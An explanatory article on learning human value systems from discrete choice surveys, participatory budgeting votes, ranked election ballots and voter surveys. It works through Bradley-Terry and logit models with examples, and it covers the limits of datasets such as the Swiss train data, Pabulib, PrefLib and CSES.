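# Learning human values from participatory budgets, elections and values surveys

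## What a value learner needs, and what discrete choice data supply

Value learning is research in artificial intelligence that aims to build programs that can work out, from records of what people choose and say, which values they hold and how much weight they give to each. A value here is a general aim that a person uses to judge options, such as security, sustainability or self-determination. A program that plans journeys or compares public policies on someone's behalf has to give up some of one aim to get more of another, and people disagree about how much to give up. Programmers could write these trade-offs in by hand, but Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that explicit representations of values are very hard to engineer. Methods that rely on hand-made specifications,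 such as value surveys, need so much human moderation that they are only used on a small scale.

Records of human preference are plentiful. Some cities run participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. Elections produce ballots, and values surveys record what people say matters to them in life. Transport planners and market researchers collect a fourth kind, discrete choice data, which record people picking one option from a small known set where each option has measured attributes such as price or travel time. Discrete choice data are the narrowest in scope of the four, but they come closest to what a value learner needs.

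### Values, groundings and value systems

A traveler can take either of two trains home. Train A takes 60 minutes, costs 40 francs, runs every half hour and is direct. Train B takes 90 minutes, costs 25 francs, runs once an hour and requires a change. Three values are relevant to the choice: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

A value label records how far an option promotes or hinders a named value. Examples are "Train A does better than train B on time efficiency" and a time-efficiency score of 3 for train A. (Some researchers use the phrase for the value's name alone.) A grounding is the full set of links between options and values in one domain, or a function that computes those links. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a grounding as one ranking of the options per value, with ties allowed.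 Its grounding function takes an option and returns a list of alignment scores, one for each value. A grounding is specific to a domain because the same value can mean different things in different domains, as comfort does for trains and hospital beds.

A value system is the relative importance that a person or group gives to each value. It can be a ranking of the values, or a set of weights that sum to 1. Suppose the grounding function gives these scores:

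| | Time efficiency | Cost efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Train B | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A consultant on the way to a client has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Her total for train A is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and her total for train B is 1. A student with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.8 for train A and 2.2 for train B. They agree about which train is fast and which is cheap, but they want different trains because their weights differ.

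That agreement is an assumption. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a society nearly agrees on what each value means, and gives medicine as a real example. Without this agreement, nobody could compare two people's weights. If comfort means a quiet carriage to one traveller and few changes to another, a weight of 0.1 on comfort means something different for each of them. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

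To get from totals to behaviour, the 2025 paper uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If options A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

For the consultant, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability of taking train A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The student, whose scores are 0.8 and 2.2, has a probability of about 0.20 of taking train A.

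A small example in the 2025 paper shows that rankings alone do not determine the scores. A person ranks three options X, Z, Y on one value and Y, Z, X on another, and overall likes X best, then Y, then Z. If X scores (1, 0), Y scores (0, 1) and Z scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the overall order. Changing Z to (0.3, 0.7) leaves both single-value rankings the same, but no weights can now reproduce the overall order, because Z's total is a weighted average of the totals for X and Y and can never come last. So a learner that fits the grounding first and the weights afterwards can end up with scores that cannot explain the person's choices. To avoid this, it has to fit the scores to the value labels and the overall choices together.

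### What an ideal dataset holds

An ideal dataset has four things, and it is worth spelling out what goes wrong without each.

1. *Options with descriptions.* A learner that sees only "option 17" can count how often people picked it. If it also sees 60 minutes and 40 francs, it can predict what people will make of a train that nobody has yet taken.

2. *Several responses from each identifiable person.* People are noisy. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to share the consultant's weights or the student's. One choice of train A moves the odds to about 79 to 21 in favour of the consultant's weights, and three such choices in a row move them to 98 to 2. The responses also need a personal identifier. In an anonymous pool of half consultants and half students, 46% of choices go to train A, which looks just like a crowd of people who barely care.

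3. *The full set of options each person faced.* If the student took train B because train A had sold out, a record of the purchase alone suggests thrift where there may be none.

4. *A link from options to values.* In the ideal record of the 2026 paper with Vamplew, each person compares two options and gives one overall preference plus one judgement per value: 1 if the first option does better, 0 if the second does, 0.5 for a tie. With three values that makes four answers for every pair. The paper tests its method in synthetic environments, where a program can generate all the answers it needs.

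The 2025 paper gives evidence that the last item is needed even when a model predicts people's choices well, because such a model may not give a usable account of why people made them. A plain Bradley-Terry model with no values in it, fitted to the Swiss train data described below, reproduced about 96% of people's choices. Yet its scores agreed with judgements about the single values only half the time or less, which is no better than chance.

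### Stated and revealed choices

Discrete choice data come in two kinds. Revealed choices are things people actually did, such as purchases logged by a supermarket scanner. Stated choices are answers to hypothetical questions. Bierlaire's lecture slides *Choice data*, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, describe the strengths of each kind, and these strengths correspond closely to the four requirements.

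With revealed choices, the analyst has to guess which options the person knew about. The attributes of the options they rejected are often missing, and each person generally supplies only one observation. With stated choices, the analyst writes the options, decides how their attributes vary and can put several questions to the same person. But stated choices are less realistic. Bierlaire's example is "A bike or a Ferrari?", which people answer with the Ferrari because they don't have to pay for it. People also tire, respond to the wording, and sometimes answer as advocates, favouring the bus because they think everybody else should take it.

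Vrtic and Axhausen met a subtler problem with real behaviour in *Forecast Based on Different Data Types*, when they studied the arrival of a new tilting train in Switzerland in 2001. In their revealed data, price and travel time both rose with distance, so they could not estimate the effect of price. A stated choice survey separates price from time by offering slow, expensive trains and fast, cheap ones. To keep the questions credible, Vrtic and Axhausen started from a trip each respondent had really made and changed its attributes.

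They could also check the hypothetical answers against what happened. Once the train was running, the number of rail trips was an estimated 6.4% higher than in 1999. The forecast from stated choices was a 5.1% rise, and the forecast from revealed choices was 3.8%. Vrtic and Axhausen call the advantage small, and some of the parameters in the revealed-choice forecast came from the stated choices. Still, the result is evidence that stated choices can help predict what people will do, at least for familiar decisions like which train to catch. It is much weaker evidence about questions where people have less experience or a stronger wish to look good.

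### The utility model

Analysts usually explain both kinds of choice with a utility model. Utility is a number for how attractive an option is to a particular person:

U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each x is an attribute, such as minutes or francs, each β is the person's coefficient for that attribute, and ε is a random term for everything the analyst cannot observe. The person takes the option with the highest utility. If the random terms follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its predictable part divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options on offer. This is the multinomial logit model, which Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, trace to the economist Daniel McFadden. With two options, it is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The learner needs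 the full set of options because leaving one out of the sum makes the probabilities wrong.

The coefficients have no natural units, but their ratios do. Dividing the coefficient for time by the coefficient for price gives the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. In Vrtic and Axhausen's stated data, business travellers would pay about 56 francs to save an hour on public transport, and commuters about 9.

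This utility model is already close to a value system. Both add up weighted scores and put the total into the same formula, but a utility model weights minutes and francs, while a value system weights time efficiency and cost efficiency. The grounding converts minutes and francs into values, and for these two values the conversion is very simple.

Not everyone chooses by weighted sum. Cao and colleagues describe several alternatives. Under the ideal point rule, people prefer a middle level of an attribute, such as the size of a car. Under the lexicographic semiorder, a person goes by the most important attribute and ignores differences too small to notice. A traveller who always takes the cheaper train unless the prices are within a franc of each other has no exchange rate between money and time, so any set of weights describes them slightly wrongly. Cao and colleagues simulated choosers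 who followed five such rules and found that flexible machine learning models generally predicted them better than a standard logit. The weighted sum is useful to a value learner because people can read the result.

### The Swiss train data

The 2025 paper takes its test case from the Swiss tilting-train research. The file is public, and Apollo, a software package for choice modelling, supplies it with a data dictionary. It holds the answers of 388 people who each chose between two train routes nine times, 3,492 choices in all. Four attributes describe every route: travel time, cost, headway (the number of minutes between one train and the next) and number of changes. Trips average about 53 minutes and 20 francs, headways run from 15 to 60 minutes, and no route has more than two changes. The file also has each person's identifier, household income, access to a car and reason for travelling: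 commuting, shopping, business or leisure. (Income is in Swiss francs, although the 2025 paper gives it in dollars.)

The data therefore meet three of the four requirements. Every option has a description, every person answers nine times under one identifier, and the two routes shown are the whole choice set. The fourth requirement, a link to values, is missing. Nobody asked the 388 travellers which route they thought more comfortable, or even which they thought better value.

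Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices, and they used rules to decide which route better served each value. The route with the shorter travel time did better on time efficiency, and the route with the lower cost did better on cost efficiency. The data had no column for comfort, so they counted a route as more comfortable if it had both the shorter headway and fewer changes. If a route was better on only one of these, they gave the pair no comfort label. This happened, for example, when one train ran every 15 minutes with one change and the other ran direct every hour.

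That happened in 28% of the pairs, nearly a thousand in all. In those pairs nothing constrained the model's score for comfort, and the authors suspect this helps explain why their simplest model put almost all its weight on comfort.

Even in the most favourable dataset, researchers constructed the value labels. Because the attributes were measured, three short rules were enough to label 3,492 pairs, and nobody had to go back to the travellers. The labels for time and cost are hard to dispute, since these values are nearly identical to columns in the data. The comfort label is easier to dispute because it relies on headway, and one could argue that a short headway is a convenience and that comfort is about the seat. Vrtic and Axhausen's respondents would pay about 6 francs more to ride in an intercity train than in a regional one, but the public file has no column for the type of train. Because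 the same rule labels the routes for all 388 people, the labels also cannot show whether travellers disagree about what comfort is.

A survey designer can avoid some of this by making comfort an attribute from the start. The R package choicedata includes a set of train choices in which each option has a comfort level from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Bierlaire's slides recommend spelling such levels out, so that "low" means hard seats, no air conditioning, no table, no power supply and no internet. The designer still has to judge what counts as comfort, but does so before the survey, and respondents can see the definition.

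### Other public choice data, and their limits

Many similar datasets are free to use. EPFL's *Choice data* page includes files on airline itineraries, parking in Spain, telephone plans and 81,086 trips in London. The best known is Swissmetro, a survey about an underground magnetic train. Because the train did not exist, the survey could only collect stated choices. Bierlaire, Axhausen and Abay (2001), in *The acceptance of modal innovation*, describe how the survey team recruited respondents. Interviewers approached rail passengers on board. To reach drivers, the team filmed number plates on the motorway and had the national licensing agency write to the owners. The 9,658 letters produced 770 usable questionnaires.

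Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, combined seven public datasets to test whether a language model can guess a new user's preferences before seeing any of that user's choices. Six of the datasets contain stated choices. The seventh records trips in London, and its creators had to reconstruct the routes, times and costs of the travel options people did not choose.

| Dataset | People | Choices each | Options | Attributes |
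|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 1,191 | 9 | Train, car, Swissmetro | Time, cost |
| London trips | 1,304 | 6–16 | Walking, cycling, public transport, driving | Time, cost, changes |
| New cars (US; China) | 384; 448 | 15 | Three vehicles | Engine type, range, charging, price, running cost, acceleration, brand origin |
| Electric cars (US) | 983 | 6 | Petrol or electric car | Price, range, access to chargers |
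| Beer (US) | 1,291 | 8 | Two six-packs or neither | Packaging, eco-labels, local brewing, price |
| Credit cards | 946 | 14–17 | Two offers | Interest, rewards, fee, bank, rebate, credit line, grace period |

These data meet the first three requirements very well, but they cover a narrow range of values. Most of the attributes concern saving money, saving time or having an easier journey. A few concern the environment, such as the beer labels for water, carbon and landfill. Benevolence, security and self-determination hardly affect the choice of a credit card.

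More data of the same kind would not fix this narrowness. Someone has to write the attribute list before the survey starts, so a value that no attribute represents cannot appear in the results. The attributes also need levels that people can compare at a glance, which is far easier for prices than for fairness. The choices mostly affect the person choosing, so they reveal little about what people think they owe to others. Choices are harder to link to values when the attributes are not time or money. A drinker who picks a locally brewed six-pack may care about the climate, local jobs or the taste, and the data do not distinguish these motives.

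Discrete choice surveys can cover more than shopping and travel. Cao and colleagues use one on energy policy, in which people weigh competing aims such as low cost and reliable supply. But each new topic needs its own survey design, list of attributes and recruits. None of the seven datasets in the table includes choices between a library and a flood wall, or between two candidates for mayor.

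## Using participatory budgeting records

In participatory budgeting, residents make some of the choices that travel and shopping surveys don't cover. People propose projects, organisers work out which are feasible and what they would cost, and residents vote on which to fund from a fixed sum. The City of Cambridge's *PB Cycle 12* page describes a recent example from Massachusetts. The city collected more than 1,100 ideas for spending $1 million in autumn 2025, and nearly 80 volunteers turned them into final proposals. In March 2026, every resident in grade 6 (about age 11) or above could vote. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the late 1980s, and by one estimate more than 11,000 cities have tried it.

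Participatory budgeting votes combine strengths of revealed and stated choice data. Voters have a real stake, as in revealed choices, because the city intends to build the winning projects. The organisers also list every option and its cost before anyone votes, as in a stated choice survey, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what people could have chosen.

### Pabulib

Three researchers founded Pabulib, short for "participatory budgeting library", in 2020 as an open collection of these votes. Most of its data come from Poland, where major cities must by law let residents decide in this way how to spend 0.5% or more of each year's budget (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, *Participatory Budgeting*, 2023).

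*LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) put Pabulib at about 1,200 files in August 2025. Pabulib has since grown to 1,987 files from 30 cities, with 37,522 projects and 8,483,967 vote records. There are fewer voters than vote records, partly because a Warsaw resident who votes on both district and citywide projects has a ballot in two files. Pabulib also warns that in three files a row represents one project's points, not a person.

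Each file covers one vote and has the extension .pb. It is plain text in three parts:

- META has facts about the vote, such as the city, the dates, the budget, the type of ballot and the rule for picking winners.
- PROJECTS has one row per project, with an id and a cost. It may add a name, a category, the people who would benefit and map coordinates.
- VOTES has one row per voter, with an id and the projects that person chose. It may add age, sex and whether the person voted online or on paper.

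The sample file in Pabulib's *The .pb File Format* has five projects, a budget of 2,500 and a limit of three choices per voter. Voter 5, a 62-year-old woman, approved projects 1, 4 and 7, which together cost 3,200, more than the whole budget. This kind of ballot did not require her to consider their total cost.

Pabulib sorts ballots into four types. On an approval ballot, the voter selects the projects they support, and on an ordinal ballot, the voter ranks some of the projects. On a cumulative ballot, the voter divides a limited number of points among projects, and on a scoring ballot, the voter gives projects scores from a permitted range. Faliszewski and colleagues describe how voting varies between Polish cities. Voters in Warsaw approve up to 15 local and 10 citywide projects. Voters in Częstochowa divide 10 points, and voters in Kraków give 3, 2 and 1 points to three projects. In Wrocław,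 each person gets one local and one citywide vote.

Amsterdam uses another kind of ballot, the budget-limited ballot, on which voters choose as many projects as they like as long as the total cost fits the budget. Researchers call this knapsack voting. Pabulib has no separate type for these ballots and files them under "approval". Its file format has an optional field for the maximum total cost, but some files omit it. In the file for a 2021 vote in Chicago's 47th Ward, the only sign that the ballots were budget-limited is the phrase "vote knapsacks" in a field that normally holds the name of a district. As shown below, a learner that misses this phrase will misread the ballots.

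Some project costs in Pabulib are artificial. When a city withdraws a project after the vote, Pabulib may set its cost to 999,999,999 so that the counting rule can't select it. A few free projects have a cost of 1. These values suit research on voting rules, but they would badly distort a model that used cost as an attribute.

Pabulib's privacy rules limit what anyone can learn about a voter. Submitters must either remove information that could identify an individual with certainty or tell the maintainers how the file might contain it, and the maintainers can delete it. A voter's age and sex usually pass this test, but a home address would not.

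### The Stanford dataset

The other main collection comes from an online voting platform that a Stanford University team runs, mostly for local governments and foundations in the United States. Gelauff and Goel (2024) released records of 125 elections, 1,499 projects and about 125,000 anonymised voters in *Participatory Budgeting Preferences Data Set*. Users of the data must agree not to identify anyone.

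Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, count 79 approval votes, 32 budget-limited votes and 13 ranking votes among the official ballots. Voters may pick up to a set number of projects on approval ballots, and on ranking ballots they also put their picks in order.

The dataset's most unusual feature is its paired ballots. In some elections the organisers let the researchers add a second, unofficial ballot after the real one, so the same person voted on the same projects in two formats. Nearly all of the 38 research ballots used a budget-limited or ranking format.

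### How the records measure up

Participatory budgeting records list a cost for every project, but the rest of the description varies a lot. Voters on the Stanford platform saw titles and descriptions, yet the published table of projects has only ids, category numbers, costs, positions on the ballot and coordinates. A learner can't infer much about a project from a category number such as 356. The dataset names the elections, so a patient researcher could try to find the original ballots.

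The Polish files are often better. Pabulib's file for the 2024 vote in Wawer, a district of Warsaw, gives names, categories and target groups for 95 projects. But the categories are loose. A minigolf course has six, including culture and environmental protection, while a first-aid course for mothers has only sport. Most of the projects list both children and seniors as their target group, so a learner can infer almost nothing from that field.

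Some of the clearest project descriptions come from votes that didn't decide anything. Pabulib includes 24 experimental files from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Damle and Faltings used them to test whether language models can infer votes. One file in Pabulib has a one-line English description of each project, such as 20 laptops for a community learning centre. But the results would not affect the participants, and Gelauff and Goel caution against assuming that such people behave like real voters.

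*Several responses from each person.* A voter usually appears once per file, and the .pb format has no standard field that links a person's ballots across years. One ballot can still contain many choices. In Warsaw's 2023 citywide vote, Pabulib records an average of 8.2 choices from 138 projects, and in one Amsterdam vote the average was 18 from 85. But each ballot covers only one moment and one list of projects, and ballots with a single choice, which are common in the Wawer file, reveal very little about a person's priorities.

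The Stanford pairs are of limited help here because each voter's second ballot, cast a few minutes after the first, covers the same projects. The pairs show how consistent a voter is, but not how that person would trade off a different set of projects.

Participatory budgeting records include the full set of options, because the file contains the whole ballot, along with the budget and usually the limit on choices. The file doesn't record how many of the 95 projects a voter read.

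Neither collection includes a link to values. Categories describe a project's topic, which doesn't show why someone voted for it. A person might vote for a sports pitch because they care about health, or because their daughter plays football.

The Wawer file has a good example of how misleading categories can be. At least four voters approved the same three projects and nothing else: a bathroom, a gym floor and a teaching garden, all at one primary school. The garden's title mentions the climate and its categories are education and environmental protection. A learner that relied on categories would record four votes for the environment, when the simplest explanation is that these people wanted money for that school. One of the four is a boy aged two. (Pabulib suggests that very low ages mean parents voted on behalf of their children.)

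Researchers can attach value scores to budget proposals afterwards, but this doesn't recover voters' reasons. Participatory value evaluation (PVE), an online consultation in which people divide points or money among policy options, often collects those reasons directly. Budget ballots don't collect them because cities only need to know which projects to fund. Machine learning research on these records has also tended to focus on which projects get funded. For example, in *Learning Aggregation Rules in Participatory Budgeting*, Fairstein, Vilenchik and Gal (2024) trained neural networks on votes and outcomes, and the networks learned a rule for choosing winners.

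### Why a ballot is not a set of pairwise choices

The Bradley-Terry model, the paired-comparison formula used on the Swiss train data, requires pairs of options. For budget-limited ballots, it is wrong to get these pairs by assuming that a voter prefers every project they chose to every project they didn't.

Suppose four projects cost 30, 50, 60 and 80, and the budget is 100. A voter picks the first two. The obvious method, which ranks each chosen project above each unchosen one, produces four preferences: 30 over 60, 30 over 80, 50 over 60 and 50 over 80.

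Now suppose that the voter's utilities are additive, meaning that a bundle of projects is worth the sum of its parts, and that the voter values the projects like this:

| Cost of project | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the voter | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The voter can afford only seven bundles, including the empty one. The bundle of projects costing 30 and 50 is worth 8. The next best options are the bundle of 30 and 60 and the 80 project alone, each worth 7, so the voter chose correctly. Yet three of the four preferences are false, because the voter likes the 60 project more than the 30 one and likes the 80 project best.

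The ballot supports one of the four comparisons. It shows that the voter prefers the 50 project to the 60 one, because the voter could have swapped them (30 and 60 come to 90) and didn't. No other single swap fits the budget. The ballot also shows that the voter values the 30 and 50 projects together at least as much as the 80 project, since the voter could have chosen the 80 project instead of the pair. A learner can't split this second comparison into statements about single projects.

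The error distorts what we infer about values because it always favours cheap projects. If the 30 project is library books and the 80 project is a flood wall, the obvious method would lead us to conclude that the voter puts culture above security. The voter actually wanted the flood wall more than anything else on the list, but it would have used up most of the money.

The Chicago vote shows how this could happen. The budget was $250,000 and the five projects cost $40,000, $54,000, $65,000, $100,000 and $100,000. A voter who chose both $100,000 projects had $50,000 left, which was enough only for the $40,000 project. That project got the most support, from 378 of the 447 voters. Some of them surely wanted it, but the ballots don't show how many chose it only because it fit the money they had left.

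A better approach is to treat the ballot as one choice from all the affordable bundles and apply the multinomial logit formula to those. With the numbers above, the probability that the voter picks 30 and 50 is exp(8) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all seven bundles, or about 0.52. This works for four projects, but with 95 projects there are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose exactly 15, too many to list. One workaround is to keep only the pairs of projects that the voter could have afforded to swap. This discards information about bundles, but the remaining pairs are valid comparisons if utilities are additive.

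Approval ballots are easier to interpret. If utilities are additive, a voter who has read the whole list and uses all 15 choices prefers each chosen project to each unchosen one. Additivity is doubtful in places, though. The Wawer ballot had four separate proposals for automatic book lockers, and a resident might want only one.

It is also unclear how much a voter values each project they approve. Faliszewski and colleagues describe two readings: a voter values all approved projects equally, or values each in proportion to its cost. Under the first reading, a Wawer voter who approved both the 65,000-złoty woodland clean-up and the 605,000-złoty cycle path repair values them equally. Under the second, that voter values the cycle path repair more than nine times as much. Most cities fund projects in order of votes received, which fits the second reading but doesn't show how much voters value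 the projects.

### What the paired ballots show about format

Researchers can use the Stanford ballot pairs to study how much of a ballot depends on the voter and how much on its format. To check that people took the second, research ballot seriously, Gelauff and Goel first measured how much each voter's official ballot overlapped, in dollars, with their own second ballot and with everyone else's. In most elections, the typical voter's official ballot overlapped with their own second ballot at least as much as with anyone else's.

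They then compared costs in 17 elections where enough people had filled in both an approval ballot and a budget-limited ballot. In 13 of them, voters picked significantly more expensive projects on average on the approval ballot, and in two they picked significantly cheaper ones. Across all 17, the average gap was about 4% of the budget, which would be $10,000 per project in a vote on $250,000. The most expensive project on each ballot hardly changed on average. This fits the Chicago arithmetic, where people choose their favourites first and then fill the remaining budget with whatever is cheap enough.

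The voters might have become thriftier when they saw a budget, or the rule might have produced the gap by itself. To separate these explanations, Gelauff and Goel took ranked ballots from 31 elections and worked out how each voter would have voted under two rules. The approval rule selects the voter's top four projects, while the budget rule goes down the list and adds each project that still fits the budget. In 23 elections, more voters had a higher average cost under the approval rule than under the budget rule, and the reverse held in only two. The same ranking produced both ballots, so differences in taste can't explain the gap.

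Thrift also seems to play some part. In eight elections, the researchers could compare people's actual budget-limited ballots with ballots inferred from the same people's rankings. The projects on the actual ballots were cheaper by about 2% of the budget on average.

Differences in ballot format are a serious problem for comparing places. If one city uses approval ballots and another uses budget-limited ones, a learner that ignores the format could conclude that the second city's residents care more about saving money. Faliszewski and colleagues compared Warsaw with Wrocław and suggest that allowing only one vote also discourages people from proposing small, cheap projects. Researchers who can choose their data should prefer long rankings, because they can use them to estimate approval and budget-limited ballots. Rankings are scarce, though, and the Stanford dataset has only 13 official ranking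 votes and 18 research ones.

### Who votes

Very few people take part in participatory budgeting. Żołądkiewicz and Kuziola (2025) report that the first vote in Sopot, where the practice first appeared in Poland, had 2,410 valid votes from more than 32,000 eligible residents, or about 7.5%. Warsaw's citywide vote for 2023 drew 78,904 ballots in a city of 1.7 million, or under 5%. The number of ballots there fell from 95,899 for 2021 to 67,615 for 2025.

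Low turnout would matter less if voters were a random sample of residents, but organisers have to recruit them. The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *3.0 Voting* page describes a campaign with 81 community partners, and staff who collected votes at events including the Queens Pride Parade and the Museum Mile Festival. The crowds at those two events probably have different priorities. Gelauff and Goel warn that recruitment can significantly affect who ends up in the data.

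Differences in motivation to vote can distort what a learner infers from the ballots. Suppose 30% of residents have children at school and are three times as likely to vote as everyone else. They would cast 56% of the ballots. If they all put schools first, a learner that took the ballots as representative would conclude that most residents do, although 70% have no child at school.

Some Pabulib files are incomplete. For several votes in Józsefváros, a district of Budapest, they contain only the online ballots, although about half of the voters used paper. Paper voters may well be older, so the missing ballots probably differ from the recorded ones.

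Researchers usually correct for unrepresentative turnout by weighting ballots. If women over 65 are 10% of residents but 5% of voters, each of their ballots counts double. Pabulib's age and sex fields make this possible for many Polish votes, but it corrects only for differences associated with age and sex. A 38-year-old mother who voted because of a message from her son's school is still used to represent all the 38-year-old women who never heard about the vote. Researchers can't weight the Stanford ballots even by age, because the cities collected demographic details in a separate survey not linked to the votes.

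## Using election ballots and votes on statements

Elections attract far more voters than participatory budgets do, and they involve more of what people value. A vote for a government is partly a vote about taxes, schools, policing, the climate and war. But an election ballot gives a learner very little information about which of these issues a voter had in mind.

### Published ballots

Most election offices publish only totals, but some places where voters rank the candidates also release the individual rankings. Many of these are collected in PrefLib, a public library of preference data that Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh started in March 2013 with 40 files, according to *A PREFLIB.ORG Retrospective*.

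PrefLib now lists 75 datasets, including 43,942 ballots from the Dublin North constituency in 2002, 14 San Francisco elections with up to 195,000 voters each, the 21 wards of Glasgow's 2007 council election, and every valid ballot from three state elections in New South Wales. Many of the other datasets do not come from elections. One treats each lap of a Formula 1 race as a voter who ranks the drivers. Even in the files on British general elections, each "voter" is a whole constituency, so a program that treated the rows as people would learn the values of constituencies.

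A PrefLib file opens with a list of the candidates, followed by one line for each distinct ranking. PrefLib's *Format Specification* gives an example from the 2002 leadership vote of Debian, a free software project:

`100: 3,1,2,4`

This means that 100 people ranked candidate 3 first, then 1, then 2, then 4 (which was "None Of The Above"). The format requires identical ballots to share a line, so the 475 ballots take up only 31 lines. In Dublin North, where 12 candidates stood, 43,942 voters submitted 19,299 different rankings.

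Another line in the Debian file is `9: 3,{1,2,4}`. It means that nine people ranked only candidate 3, and whoever prepared the file tied the other three for last place. PrefLib calls such files "imbued" and usually supplies the original too. A value learner should use the original, because voters may leave out candidates they don't know about as well as candidates they dislike.

### What a ballot leaves out

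Ranked ballots avoid a problem with budget-limited ballots, where one project's cost can crowd out another. A sincere ranking of all 12 Dublin North candidates therefore gives 66 valid pairwise comparisons. But the file describes each candidate only by name and party abbreviation, and has nothing like the travel times and prices that made the Swiss train data so easy to use.

Ballots are also anonymous, to protect voters from bribes and threats. Nobody can link a person's 2002 ballot to the one they cast five years later, or to their age, sex or street, and a better file format would not change this. A learner therefore gets one response per person, however long that response is.

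A single response can be consistent with almost any set of priorities. Suppose three candidates are standing for mayor, and everybody agrees on how well each would serve two values, security and sustainability. A shopkeeper gives security a weight of 0.7 and sustainability 0.3, while a climate campaigner reverses these weights.

| | Security | Sustainability | Shopkeeper's total | Campaigner's total |
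|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Lund | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Diaz | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both voters rank Park first, Lund second and Diaz third. Anyone who gives security more than a quarter of the total weight will cast this ballot.

Allowing for noise makes little difference. A common model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the voter picks a favourite from all three candidates and then a favourite from the remaining two. Multiplying the logit probabilities of the two choices gives the shopkeeper a 58% chance of producing this ballot and the campaigner a 46% chance. A learner that began with even odds between the two sets of weights would move only to about 55 to 45 in favour of the shopkeeper's.

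The voters' ballots would differ if a fourth candidate, Ito, scored 0 on security and 4 on sustainability. The campaigner would rank Ito first and the shopkeeper would rank Ito third. What we can learn about voters' values from their ballots therefore depends on which candidates are standing.

This example is also generous in assuming that both people voted according to their values. Voters may choose a person they trust, a party their family has always supported, or a candidate from their own town. They may also vote tactically. If the campaigner could mark only one name and thought Ito had no chance, she might vote for Park to keep Diaz out.

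PrefLib has some data that help address tactical voting. During French presidential elections since 2002, researchers have invited voters to try other ballot formats. In the 2002 experiment, over 75% of voters at the chosen polling stations also filled in an approval ballot, producing 2,597 ballots on 16 candidates. An approval ballot lets voters support both the candidate they like best and the one they think can win, but it doesn't show which is which.

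### Surveys of voters

Interviewers can ask people about things a ballot doesn't record. The largest collection of such interviews across countries is the Comparative Study of Election Surveys (CSES), called the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems until January 2026. National research teams ask a representative sample of citizens a shared set of questions soon after an election.

GESIS's *CSES Integrated Module Dataset (IMD)* combines the first five rounds of CSES, from 1996 to 2021. It covers over 395,000 respondents from 230 elections and includes their opinions of more than 800 parties. The sixth round is still growing. In December 2025 it had 18 election studies with 33,871 respondents, according to its codebook (CSES 2025). The download page (CSES 2026) lists 29 studies for the release of 17 November 2026, including Germany in 2025 and Hungary in 2026.

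Each record in the CSES (2022) survey covers one person and includes their background characteristics. The questionnaire asks how they voted in the current election and the previous one. It also asks them to rate the six largest parties and the party leaders from 0 (strongly dislike) to 10 (strongly like), to place each party and themselves on a left-right scale, and to name any party they feel close to.

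These answers help separate the reasons for a vote. Suppose an Austrian interviewed in 2024 rated the Greens 9 and the Social Democrats 7, but voted for the Social Democrats. If she rated the Social Democratic leader 9 and the Green leader 4, she may have voted for the person. If she said she was close to the Social Democrats, she probably voted out of habit. If neither applies, she may have thought a Green vote would be wasted. In countries such as Finland and Poland, where people have to vote for a named candidate, the survey asks directly whether they meant to vote only for the party or for that candidate as well.

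The survey has two more advantages over ballots. It includes party ratings from people who didn't vote, and it records where each respondent thinks each party stands. A researcher can therefore check whether respondents agree about what the parties stand for, at least on a left-right scale. The labels for the Swiss train routes came from a single rule, so they couldn't show whether travellers disagreed about comfort.

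But the survey doesn't record the values behind people's answers. Someone might choose 7 on the left-right scale because they want lower taxes, stricter policing or more traditional schools. Researchers also usually can't follow a person over time, because each election has a new sample, with a few exceptions such as a Russian study in 1999 and 2000. Most people therefore report one vote and their memory of an earlier one. They give their ratings after the result is known, and some probably rate a party higher because they voted for it.

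The files code a refusal as 97 and "don't know" as 98, so a program that doesn't remove these codes will treat them as very high ratings. PrefLib has rankings from 174 of these studies, made by sorting the parties by rating. It describes the ratings as showing how far people agree with a party's views, but in the current questionnaire, people rate only how much they like the party. Someone can agree with a party's views and still dislike it because of its scandals.

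### Describing parties by their programmes

The main way to make election data more informative about values is to describe each party by its attributes. The best-known source of attributes is the Manifesto Project, whose coders split each party's election programme into short statements and assign each statement to one of 56 categories, such as environmental protection, law and order or welfare state expansion. This gives the percentage of each party's statements that fall in each category. For example, 12% of a party's statements might be about the environment and 2% about law and order.

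Expert placements of parties are an alternative. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place European parties on numerical scales for the economy, European integration and other issues. The experts can consider how a party behaves in office as well as what it promises. The national teams behind the CSES also place the parties in their own countries from left to right. These sources are easy to link to the voter data because CSES (2025) gives each major party's identifier in the Manifesto Project, the Chapel Hill survey and two other databases.

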